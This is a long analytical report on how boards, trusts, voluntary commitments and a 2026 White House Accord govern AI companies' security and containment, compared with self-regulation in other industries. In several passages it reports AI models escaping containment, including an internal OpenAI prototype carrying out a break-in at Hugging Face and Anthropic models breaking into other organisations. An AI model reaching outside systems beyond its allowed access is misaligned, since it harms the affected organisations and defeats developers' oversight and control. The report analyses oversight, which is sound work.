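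There is no public record of the committee halting a release, including that of GPT-6.1 Astra. It may still have influenced decisions, since it works in private and executives may drop a plan they expect it to reject. Under OpenAI's framework, though, the chief executive or his designee makes the initial decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. The power to halt a release would not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI never planned to release the prototype that carried out most of it. To stop the break-in, the committee would have had to know what was going wrong and change the test procedures.

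The clearest example of an OpenAI board overruling management, unrelated to the committee, came on 17 November 2023, when the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Staff revolted, investors applied pressure, and he returned four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The episode shows that directors with full legal authority can still lose if the company cannot run without the people who oppose them. It doesn't show how a board would fare in a dispute over security, because a later review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about safety.

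A board also depends on staff to bring it bad news. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a week after OpenAI dismissed them from its safety and alignment staff. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The three said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts. They are in a dispute with their former employer, but if they are right, the committee may hear less about the next series of warnings.

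One advantage of OpenAI's arrangement over the other structures is that public officials helped write the terms and check that the company follows them. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would sue if necessary. California has already sued, although its case is based on nuisance and unfair business practice law rather than directors' duties.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

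Anthropic gave a separate trust the power to choose most of its directors, currently four of seven. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, and no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove certain directors. In the original design, the trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

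The seven co-founders have the deciding vote on the other three. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, they control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, and a majority of the seven decides how to use it. Public investors therefore cannot easily force the company to put profit first or to be more careful.

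Trustees serve one-year terms, and sitting trustees elect new ones. The founders helped select the first group. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the design is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. If its directors refused to act against him, the trustees would have to replace those directors first. That could change the company's direction over several months, but it would be a slow way to stop a test due to start within days. Frazier also said he had seen no explicit requirement that executives leave the release of a dangerous model to the board. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, the trust received safety reports and deployment decisions before a release,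 but it was only consulted and had no veto.

Critics have long doubted whether Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could defy stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The 2026 prospectus partly answers this criticism. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it to mean that the founders and employees can overrule the trust if they act together. On this reading, the trust is better protected from outside investors than from the founders and employees, whose decisions it exists to check.

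By July 2026, directors appointed by the trust held a majority of the board. There is no public record of the trust removing a director or blocking a release. One possible test came in February 2026, when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if it could not control a model. Under the policy then in force, the board had to approve changes and the trust had a right to be consulted. The public does not know whether any director or trustee objected.

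Anthropic has since added a safety and risk committee to its board. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. According to the same filing, Anthropic is using an exemption from Nasdaq's rules to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the board's nominations and governance committee.

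### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta went further in one respect by creating an outside body and promising to obey its rulings. The Oversight Board, launched in 2019, reviews decisions to remove or keep posts on Meta's platforms. Meta chose the first co-chairs, who helped choose the other members. A separate trust funded by Meta pays the members, and its trustees can remove a member for misconduct but not for an unwelcome ruling.

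*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two members of Meta's Oversight Board, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions. The Board has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part. That figure doesn't show how important the rejected recommendations were, and partial adoption can mean very little. Even so, because the Board publishes its decisions and reasons, its public record is much fuller than that of Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's committee.

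Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to create similar bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and members from around the world. They criticise Anthropic's trust for its "near-total opacity" and its trustees' short terms. Their proposal would give people outside the company a more visible representative, but those people still would not elect it.

Meta's Oversight Board is only a partial model for AI security. Meta can restore a wrongly deleted post after a ruling, but a developer cannot recover stolen weights. The Board also publishes the facts of each case, which a body reviewing unfixed security flaws could not always do. Its rulings bind Meta on particular posts but not on overall policy. When Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, the Board could only criticise how it did so. A similar body for AI might rule on a single model but have no say over the developer's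 security budget.

### What companies promise about board oversight

In a December 2025 review, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A score of 0% means the framework does not mention a practice, 50% means it covers the practice moderately well, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher made the first assessment of the governance criteria, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

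Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. On board-level risk committees, OpenAI and Naver, a South Korean company, each scored 90%. Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a management decision.

| Practice described in the framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Naver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board risk committee | 90% | 25% | 90% |
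| Risk reports to senior management and the board | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| Internal audit | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Executive risk officer | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Oversight body outside the board | 0% | 75% | 0% |

Naver's scores show why a committee is not enough. Its board has the final say, but its framework describes almost no way for information about risk to reach the directors. OpenAI's framework describes good reports but no internal audit, so its directors depend largely on the people whose work they are judging.

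The scores measure only what companies wrote, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, or badly despite good private practices. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released its model Grok 4 without a safety document despite promising to share test results. They also acknowledge that the scoring involves judgement and that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, one of the companies scored. Anthropic's 25% predates its new committee, so the company would probably score higher today.

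### Whether an auditor's report binds directors

In October 2026 Scott Kupor argued that an auditor's report to a company's board creates a duty with legal force. Kupor is vice chair of the US government's "Super Intelligence" task force and a former managing partner of a venture capital firm, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. His claim would give boards a larger role, and it matters because the White House Accord, which sends auditors' findings to a board committee, is not itself legally binding.

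Kupor is partly right. Suppose an auditor tells directors that a test environment has a route to the internet, and they ignore the report. If a model later escapes and the company suffers a large loss, a stockholder can argue that the directors knowingly disregarded a warning. The report would be much better evidence than the pension funds had against SolarWinds' directors. Stockholders with a proper purpose can ask to inspect board minutes and papers, so they might obtain the report.

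But the duty to respond to warnings existed before the report, which only makes a breach easier to prove. Directors could probably satisfy the duty by asking managers for a repair plan and accepting a weak one in good faith. They would still owe it only to the company and its stockholders, so if the escaped model damaged a hospital's computers, the hospital could not sue them for a breach. The hospital could perhaps use the report in a negligence case against the company, to show that the company knew about the danger, but it would first have to find out that the report existed.

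An auditor's report has some legal force, though much less than an order to fix the problems it describes. If Kupor wants directors to owe the public a duty, a legislature would probably have to require companies to fix those problems or give victims a right to sue.

### Which failures a board can correct

A board can correct managers who act against the company's own interest. It can delay a launch that the chief executive wants to rush to meet a deadline, or insist that warnings from on-call staff reach someone with the authority to stop a test. In the invented theft example, if managers spent only $30m on security because they wanted a faster release, a competent board could raise the figure to $61m.

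A board is much less likely to raise security spending to the $214m that would be best for everyone, since the company would lose by it. Directors of a public benefit corporation may choose to do so, and OpenAI's directors have a stronger reason than most because of the mission rule. But the people who would benefit cannot make them spend it, and this is the biggest difference between a board and external governance.

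A board also cannot bind other companies, so better directors at one company would not make its rivals slow down. As thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

Adding a director to represent the public would be of limited help, because directors have to keep the company's secrets. Such a director could read about a flaw that put a hospital at risk and vote to repair it. If the other directors voted to wait, the duty of confidentiality would usually prevent the director from warning the hospital.

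## What AI companies' voluntary security promises have delivered

A director who loses a vote on security usually has to keep quiet about it, but anyone can read a public promise and ask whether the company has kept it. AI companies have made security promises to two American presidents and in their own safety frameworks. Outsiders can often check whether a company published what it promised, but they have much more trouble finding out how well it protects its models.

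### The 2023 commitments to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. One commitment was to keep the weights of unreleased models in a suitably secure environment, give access only to staff who needed it for their jobs, and run programmes to detect insiders who might steal or leak them. Another was to reward outsiders who reported weaknesses. None of the eight required companies to contain models under test, although the companies did promise to check whether their models could copy themselves.

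The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to provide one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored all 16 companies. They turned 30 passages from the commitments into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company got a point if its own published documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the passage described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

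OpenAI scored highest, satisfying 25 of the 30 questions (83.3%). Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies.

Scores for protecting model weights were among the worst. Five frontier developers earned any points for it:

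| Company | Secure storage of weights | Insider threat programme | Access only for relevant staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google | No | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |

Wang and colleagues give two averages for this commitment, 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The gap matches an inconsistency in the score for Palantir, a data analysis company, which is 0% in one part of the paper and 100% in another. Both averages are low, partly because the White House asked all 16 companies for the same things, even though some largely do not develop models and so had few weights to protect.

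### What the scores measure

A "No" in the table means that the scorers found no public document that met their standard, so the company may still have had protection. Anthropic's "No" for access, for example, does not show that all employees could copy the weights. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and that one concerned the abilities and limits of their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its promises without publishing the evidence, and that too much detail about security could help a thief.

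The scores can also be too generous. A company earned a point for a helpful step even if it also did something that worked against the same commitment. A published description of a security programme does not show that the programme works. OpenAI's high score is consistent with its later failures, because the scorers did not test its defences and the commitments did not cover the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

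MIT Technology Review got a somewhat better impression by asking the companies directly. It contacted the first seven signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that the magazine found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats. Yet Wang and colleagues found a public description of an insider threat programme at only one of the seven, Anthropic. The others may have had programmes they did not describe publicly, or they may have told the magazine more than they could document.

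It is also unclear how much the companies did because of the commitments. All 16 published what their models could do, but this helps sell the models anyway. The first seven signatories scored 69.0%, against 44.6% for those that joined in September 2023, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven's existing practices were closer to the commitments. Nobody had recorded what the companies were doing before they signed, so the scores cannot measure what the commitments changed.

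It was also unclear who was responsible for the promises after the Biden administration ended. In late 2024 FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep their commitments under President Trump, and only some explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The US government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI but left the voluntary commitments in place, so a company could neglect them without having to announce that it had withdrawn.

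### Who has published a framework

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks. Several of them had already signed the White House commitments, and four more companies joined later. This promise was easy to check, and by December 2025 METR had counted twelve published frameworks. Six of the original sixteen signatories were missing from its list: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

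All twelve frameworks except Naver's cover the security of model weights. These eleven differ in which attackers they are meant to stop and in how precisely they describe the defences. The table compares seven of the frameworks as they stood in December 2025.

| Company | Attackers the framework names | Measures it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states using untargeted methods | Analysis of likely attacks, audits, and trial attacks by outside experts |
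| OpenAI | None | Six areas of practice, such as access management |
| Google DeepMind | Those in RAND's SL2 to SL4, depending on what the model can do | A recommended security level for each danger |
| Microsoft | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | Encrypted weights, restricted access, trial attacks |
| Amazon | None | Named encryption standards, hardware security keys, isolated networks |
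| Meta | None | Access for a small group, and protection against hacking |
| xAI | A motivated attacker without state backing | "Appropriate" security standards |

Amazon's framework is the most specific about technology. An inspector could confirm that the company encrypts its weights as described, but would not know whether a crime syndicate could steal them. Anthropic named the attackers it meant to stop, which is closer to what the public needs to know, but checking that promise would require skilled testers to try to break in. AI Lab Watch finds OpenAI's standard so vague that it would be hard to tell whether the company was meeting it.

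Few companies promise to stop states from stealing their models, and these promises mostly concern future models. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, says its highest level of security should withstand determined, state-supported attempts at theft. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it. Microsoft says that security for its highest risk level needs further work and investment, and lists measures it would "likely" require. A company can keep all of these promises for years without being secure against states, as long as none of its models reaches the level that triggers them.

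OpenAI's framework also did not yet define its strictest security standard, the one for models at the "Critical" level. OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Outsiders could not have learned from the framework what safeguards OpenAI would add for Astra in August 2026.

### Models that never go on sale

Many frameworks require a company to test a model before release and to add protection if the results are worrying, but companies might not test internal models in the same way. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 analysis, warns that some internal models may never go through the tests that would trigger stronger security. It lists several types that could be especially dangerous to lose, including models without safeguards, which companies use in safety tests, and models that researchers have deliberately trained to behave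 badly.

Unusually, OpenAI's framework requires extra protection for a model with Critical abilities even if the company never plans to release it. The requirement does not cover an internal model that is more dangerous than the company's products but below the Critical level, or one that nobody has tested. The research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in was also an internal model. Attack Surface AI recommends that companies keep a full list of such models and assess each one for risk. It cites Anthropic as a company that has done part of this publicly, by including a list of internal models, grouped by name, in its February 2026 Risk Report.

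### When the company changes its promise

All twelve frameworks provide for updates, and each company decides how to revise its own. A company may have good reason to do so, such as discovering a new kind of attack or finding that a measure it promised does not work. But it can also lower a standard that it is about to miss.

In 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard shortly before it had to meet it. The company's policy required the standard, called ASL-3, for models with certain dangerous abilities, and ASL-3 was supposed to cover theft by the company's own employees. Anthropic excluded insiders who could request access to systems that process the model weights. According to AI Lab Watch, this exception probably covers many employees, and an outside hacker who takes over one of their accounts could gain the same access. AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic could not meet the earlier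 version, but the company may simply have decided that the original wording was unrealistic. In either case, the change allowed Anthropic to announce that it met the standard.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it rewrote this policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Citing competition, it withdrew its promise to pause training if it could not control a model. The earlier version had already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent protection, but Anthropic promised that it would then acknowledge the overall risk and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

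A pause is hard to defend if it loses one company its lead and makes the world no safer, but every developer can make that argument. While the earlier policy was still in force, AI Lab Watch predicted that companies would probably abandon their security plans because strong security is costly, and concluded that it requires coordination between companies. If that is right, the old promise was less reassuring than it looked, because Anthropic was most likely to drop it when rivals were close behind, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

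The rewrite did not stop Anthropic from being cautious. The company withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general sale although its policy did not require that, and in the summer it suspended some training after its models broke into other organisations. But the rewrite did remove a public commitment that employees, customers and journalists could have cited if the company had decided to carry on.

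Anthropic now publishes more about its security. According to Attack Surface AI, the February Risk Report describes a control that lets only approved programs run, which is one of RAND's SL4 measures. It also describes limits on how fast data can leave the company's network, although software enforces these limits and SL4 calls for hardware. The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out security goals for roughly the following year and shows how much work remains. These documents reveal more about Anthropic's defences than a promise to pause does, but the company can postpone a goal more easily than a condition it must meet before training continues.

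Attack Surface AI still puts the security of frontier developers at about SL3, which is not enough to stop state attackers. It also points to several lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026. The company revealed information about Mythos prematurely through a misconfigured publishing system, then accidentally exposed the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code. Neither mistake involved model weights, so they are weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights. The unauthorised access to Mythos through a contractor is more worrying.

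California law now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which gives these promises some legal force. But each company writes its own framework and can make compliance easier by promising less.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. All of these companies except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon had both signed in 2023.

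The Accord has four layers of control, described by Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
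- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes what they identify.

These layers cover containment, which the 2023 commitments left out. Mascellino notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside systems. The companies therefore wrote this promise after failures of the kind it is meant to prevent. The four layers do not mention the theft of model weights, which the 2023 commitments covered.

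The Accord also calls for someone outside each company to check it, whereas in 2023 nobody had that task. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord does not set up a common auditor chosen by the government or a single method of testing. Two companies could hire different auditors, give them different access and both say that they had complied. The wording of the four layers, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, requires reports to the board committee but not to the public.

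*Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Accord "carries no legal weight". Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies understood they had to police themselves. The signatories agreed that it might make sense to turn the measures into law over time, and said they were committed to them in any case.

AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that companies were already taking some of the steps in the Accord or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had already committed to independent evaluators. The Accord may still affect companies that had done less, and it gives the public a single list against which to compare all six signatories. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that it balances regulation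 with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Pascal's argument is stronger than Narayanan's where good security puts a company behind its rivals, because the Accord does not penalise signatories that fall short or bind developers that never signed.

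### The dates set in December

The Accord at first had no timetable. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. SpaceX represented xAI, which it now owns. The White House then announced the dates that CNA reported.

| Date | What the companies agreed to | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | Whether the company names an auditor |
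| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Whether the meeting happened, if the company reports it |

The dates improve on the 2023 commitments because people can now tell when a company is late, but they are mostly for setting things up. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and give it very little to examine for months. Since the minimum standards are internal, it could also adopt ones that its existing practices already meet. The promise of a board meeting is the weakest, because a company that only aimed to hold one has not broken its word if it never does.

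None of these deadlines had passed by early December 2026, so it is too soon to say whether the companies will meet them. A missed deadline would at least show that a company did not treat the Accord as urgent. If all six companies meet every deadline, the public will know that they have auditors and standards, but will still need to know what the auditors found and whether the companies acted on it.

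### What silence tells the public

A company's silence about its security may be only weak evidence of poor protection, because well-protected companies may also keep quiet to avoid helping attackers. Suppose that 50 of 100 hypothetical companies protect their weights well and 50 protect them badly. Of the well-protected companies, 20 publish convincing details and 30 publish nothing. Of the badly protected ones, 5 publish equally convincing details and 45 publish nothing. Of the 75 silent companies, 30 (40%) are well protected, compared with 50% of all the companies.

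A company that rewards people for reporting flaws has good reason to advertise the scheme, because outsiders will not respond to an offer they have never heard of. If 50 of 100 companies had a scheme and 48 of them advertised it, only 2 of the 52 silent companies, or about 4%, would have one. Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of such rewards for AI systems at eight of the 16 signatories. This is much better evidence of a neglected promise than the low scores for protecting weights, although rewards are a less important measure.

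A published statement can also tell the public very little. Suppose 20 of the badly protected companies in the first example had published vague assurances that looked as good as the details from the 20 well-protected ones. Half of the companies that published and half of those that stayed silent would then be well protected, so a reader would learn nothing from whether a company had published. This is a reason to ask for precise, verifiable promises, as Wang and colleagues recommend, because a poorly protected company would find them harder to imitate.

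The absence of a known theft is not very reassuring either, because a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, and both the thief and the company may have reasons to say nothing. Public evidence therefore cannot show whether frontier models are safer from theft than they were when the first companies signed in 2023. The promises did not prevent several containment failures, most of which became public because the companies disclosed them.

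Companies could presumably disclose more without giving attackers much help, since at least one had already published enough to earn a point on each of the three questions about protecting weights, including whether it had an insider threat programme. Anthropic keeps a public page that lists its voluntary commitments and what it says it has done about each. The page does not prove that Anthropic has kept its word, but it gives outsiders specific claims to question. Every other signatory could publish a similar page.

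## What voluntary self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI companies made their first joint security promises in 2023, so their record is short, and outsiders can check only parts of it. Device makers, website owners, card networks, chemical companies and nuclear operators have tried to regulate themselves for longer. Some of their schemes probably made people safer, while others mainly gave companies something to show the public.

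### Britain's code for connected devices

In October 2018 the British government published a voluntary code for makers of internet-connected products such as cameras, toys and door locks. Many of these products came with the same password on every unit, so anyone who knew it could take over thousands of them. The code's 13 guidelines included requests that manufacturers stop using shared passwords, provide a public way to report security flaws, and keep their software up to date.

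The guideline on reporting flaws costs little to follow, and outsiders can easily check whether a manufacturer has published a contact and a policy. The IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, looked for such policies at more than 300 manufacturers around the world and found them at just under 10% in 2018 and about 27% in 2022. At that pace, it would have taken until the late 2030s for every manufacturer to have one.

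Ministers had warned from the start that they would legislate if companies did not act quickly. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in 2022, and its security rules took effect in April 2024. They ban shared default passwords and require manufacturers to publish a contact for reporting flaws and to state how long they will provide security updates. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to £10m or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

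The code still helped, because it gave Parliament requirements that engineers had already discussed and some companies had already adopted. The survey cannot show how much of the rise the code caused, since it covered manufacturers that had never endorsed it. But four years after the government publicly asked for this cheap, visible measure, only about a quarter of the surveyed companies had adopted it.

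### Privacy promises and seals

American websites made privacy promises in the late 1990s, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was deciding whether to ask Congress for a privacy law. The FTC judged websites by four principles: a site should tell people what data it collects, give them choices about how it uses the data, let them see and correct it, and keep it secure.

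Privacy promises quickly became more common on websites. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) reports that 14% of sites in a random sample had any statement about privacy in 1998, compared with 66% in 1999 and 88% in 2000. Part of the increase may reflect differences between the samples, since the 1999 and 2000 samples came from heavily visited sites.

The content of the promises improved much less. In 2000, FTC staff read the privacy statements of 335 randomly chosen sites and 91 of the 100 busiest. Only 20% of the random sites that collected personal information at least partly addressed all four principles, compared with 42% of the busiest. A site could count toward the 88% just by writing "This is a secure order form". The staff judged only what the sites said, so the share that protected people's data may have been even lower.

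The commissioners voted three to two to issue the report, which recommended that Congress pass a privacy law. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed" and the change of course unwarranted, since the FTC had accepted self-regulation a year earlier. Swindle's objection has some force, because the share of sites that addressed all four principles had doubled in a year, from 10% to 20%. In 2001 a new FTC chairman dropped the request, and Congress passed no general privacy law in the following decade.

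The industry's own method of enforcement was the privacy seal, a badge that a site could display if a certifying organisation approved it. In 2000, 8% of the random sites and 45% of the busiest had one. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether the seals identified trustworthy sites. Its data came from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up to websites with new email addresses to count the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' programs to check them for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

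| | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy, with the seal | Untrustworthy, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 5.4% | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% | 2.5% |

Sites with a seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, in which untrustworthy sites gain the most from a seal and apply for one if the checks are easy to pass. TRUSTe relied largely on applicants' own assessments and charged fees to the companies it certified. It had revoked two certifications in ten years. From January 2003, it received 3,416 complaints about its members and concluded that no complaint required a member to change anything.

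TRUSTe (2006) replied to an early version of Edelman's study that about 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal, and that every site it certified had to make changes first. Both claims could be true without contradicting the study. If the worst sites are the most eager to apply, a certifier can improve each of them a little and still have members that are worse than average. A stronger reply would have been that SiteAdvisor's tests differed from TRUSTe's own rules, which set no limit on how much email a site could send. But people who saw the seal probably expected it to cover such things. In 2014 TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped annual checks in more than 1,000 cases.

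BBBOnLine checked applicants more closely, and its members did better, but the difference was not statistically significant and depended on only three untrustworthy sites. Among sites that offered downloads or email sign-up forms, its members were estimated to do slightly worse. The stricter checks also created a backlog of applications, and BBBOnLine later closed the programme to new members. A certifier that competes for customers may find it hard to stay popular while applying strict checks.

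### A stolen key at Microsoft

Microsoft largely decided for itself how to protect the cloud services that governments use for email. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations. They got in by forging credentials with a cryptographic key they had somehow taken from Microsoft.

The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that studied major hacks, reported in April 2024 that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the attack. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the work caused a large outage. Other cloud providers replaced their keys automatically. The board judged the intrusion preventable, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said it needed an overhaul.

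The US State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using detailed activity records that the department paid extra for. In September 2023 Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the hackers had obtained the key. It later realised that it had no evidence for the central part of this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024, shortly before the board finished its review.

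A thief can copy a signing key, like a model's weights, without anyone noticing. Microsoft had money, expert staff and customers who cared about security, which are the main reasons people give for trusting AI companies to protect their models. It still did not adopt a measure that its competitors already used.

The board could neither fine Microsoft nor force it to hand over documents, but its findings seem to have had an effect. Within weeks, Microsoft said it would put security ahead of new features and tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. Public criticism from a credible outsider can therefore change a company without a formal penalty. But this pressure lasts only as long as the outsider does, and in January 2025 the US government dismissed the board's members.

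### Payment cards

Banks, shops and payment companies all handle the same card numbers, so a thief who breaks into one careless shop can defraud customers of many banks. The large card networks responded with a common standard, which Mitch and colleagues describe as 12 requirements under six goals. Many of the requirements are specific, such as controls on network access and a map of where card data flows. A business may use a different measure if it can show that the measure meets the same objective.

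When a shop is careless, card networks such as Visa and Mastercard can charge the member bank that processes its payments, and the bank usually passes the cost on to the shop. A shop that refuses to comply could eventually lose the ability to accept cards, and few shops could survive that. The networks could enforce their rules without legislation because they already controlled something that every member needed.

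Even so, compliance has been patchy. Verizon, a telecommunications company that also assesses businesses against the standard, reported that only about 28% of the organisations it studied were still fully compliant when checked between annual reviews in 2019. The approved scanners that test shops' websites have also missed serious flaws. In a study cited by Mitch and colleagues, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built a shop with known weaknesses and tried six scanners on it. None fully followed the scanning guidelines, and some shops received certificates despite major vulnerabilities. They then examined 1,203 real shopping sites and found at least one disqualifying violation on 86% of them.

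These figures show that penalties are much less effective when the people checking for violations miss them. Fraud might have been much worse without the standard, so the figures do not establish that it failed.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Polls found that people mostly did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to restore its reputation on its own.

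The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices between them. Companies had to work towards lower pollution, for example, but each chose its own target. They assessed their own progress every year, and the chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so.

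*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the programme's members with chemical companies that had not joined, using the reports of toxic emissions that US law required from factories. The data covered 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The study weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

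Companies that polluted more than average for their sector were more likely to be members, as were large companies and well-known ones. Both groups had a lot to gain from a better image. Membership did not make companies clean up faster. After 1990, the yearly rate at which non-members cut emissions rose by about 11 percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about 2.

In a separate test, King and Lenox compared each company with its sector and found that members also improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for lasting differences between companies, so they were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm. They were more confident that it had not helped members improve faster than others. Members may have reported emissions more accurately at the start, and the programme may have raised standards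 among non-members by drawing attention to them. The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period.

Responsible Care did better on accidents than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied chemical plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. They also found that members' plants released about 16% more toxic pollution than comparable plants. One likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and stops its production, while most of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. Shared advice can help companies prevent losses they already want to avoid, but it gives them little reason to spend money protecting other people. On that reasoning, a voluntary scheme for AI would do more to prevent theft of model weights than to keep models contained during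 testing.

The chemical industry later tightened the programme. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry responded to the research by pointing to a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party checks. According to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, a federal report credited King and Lenox's work with directly helping to improve the original programme. Outside measurement therefore exposed the weakness and seems to have helped correct it, more than ten years after the programme began.

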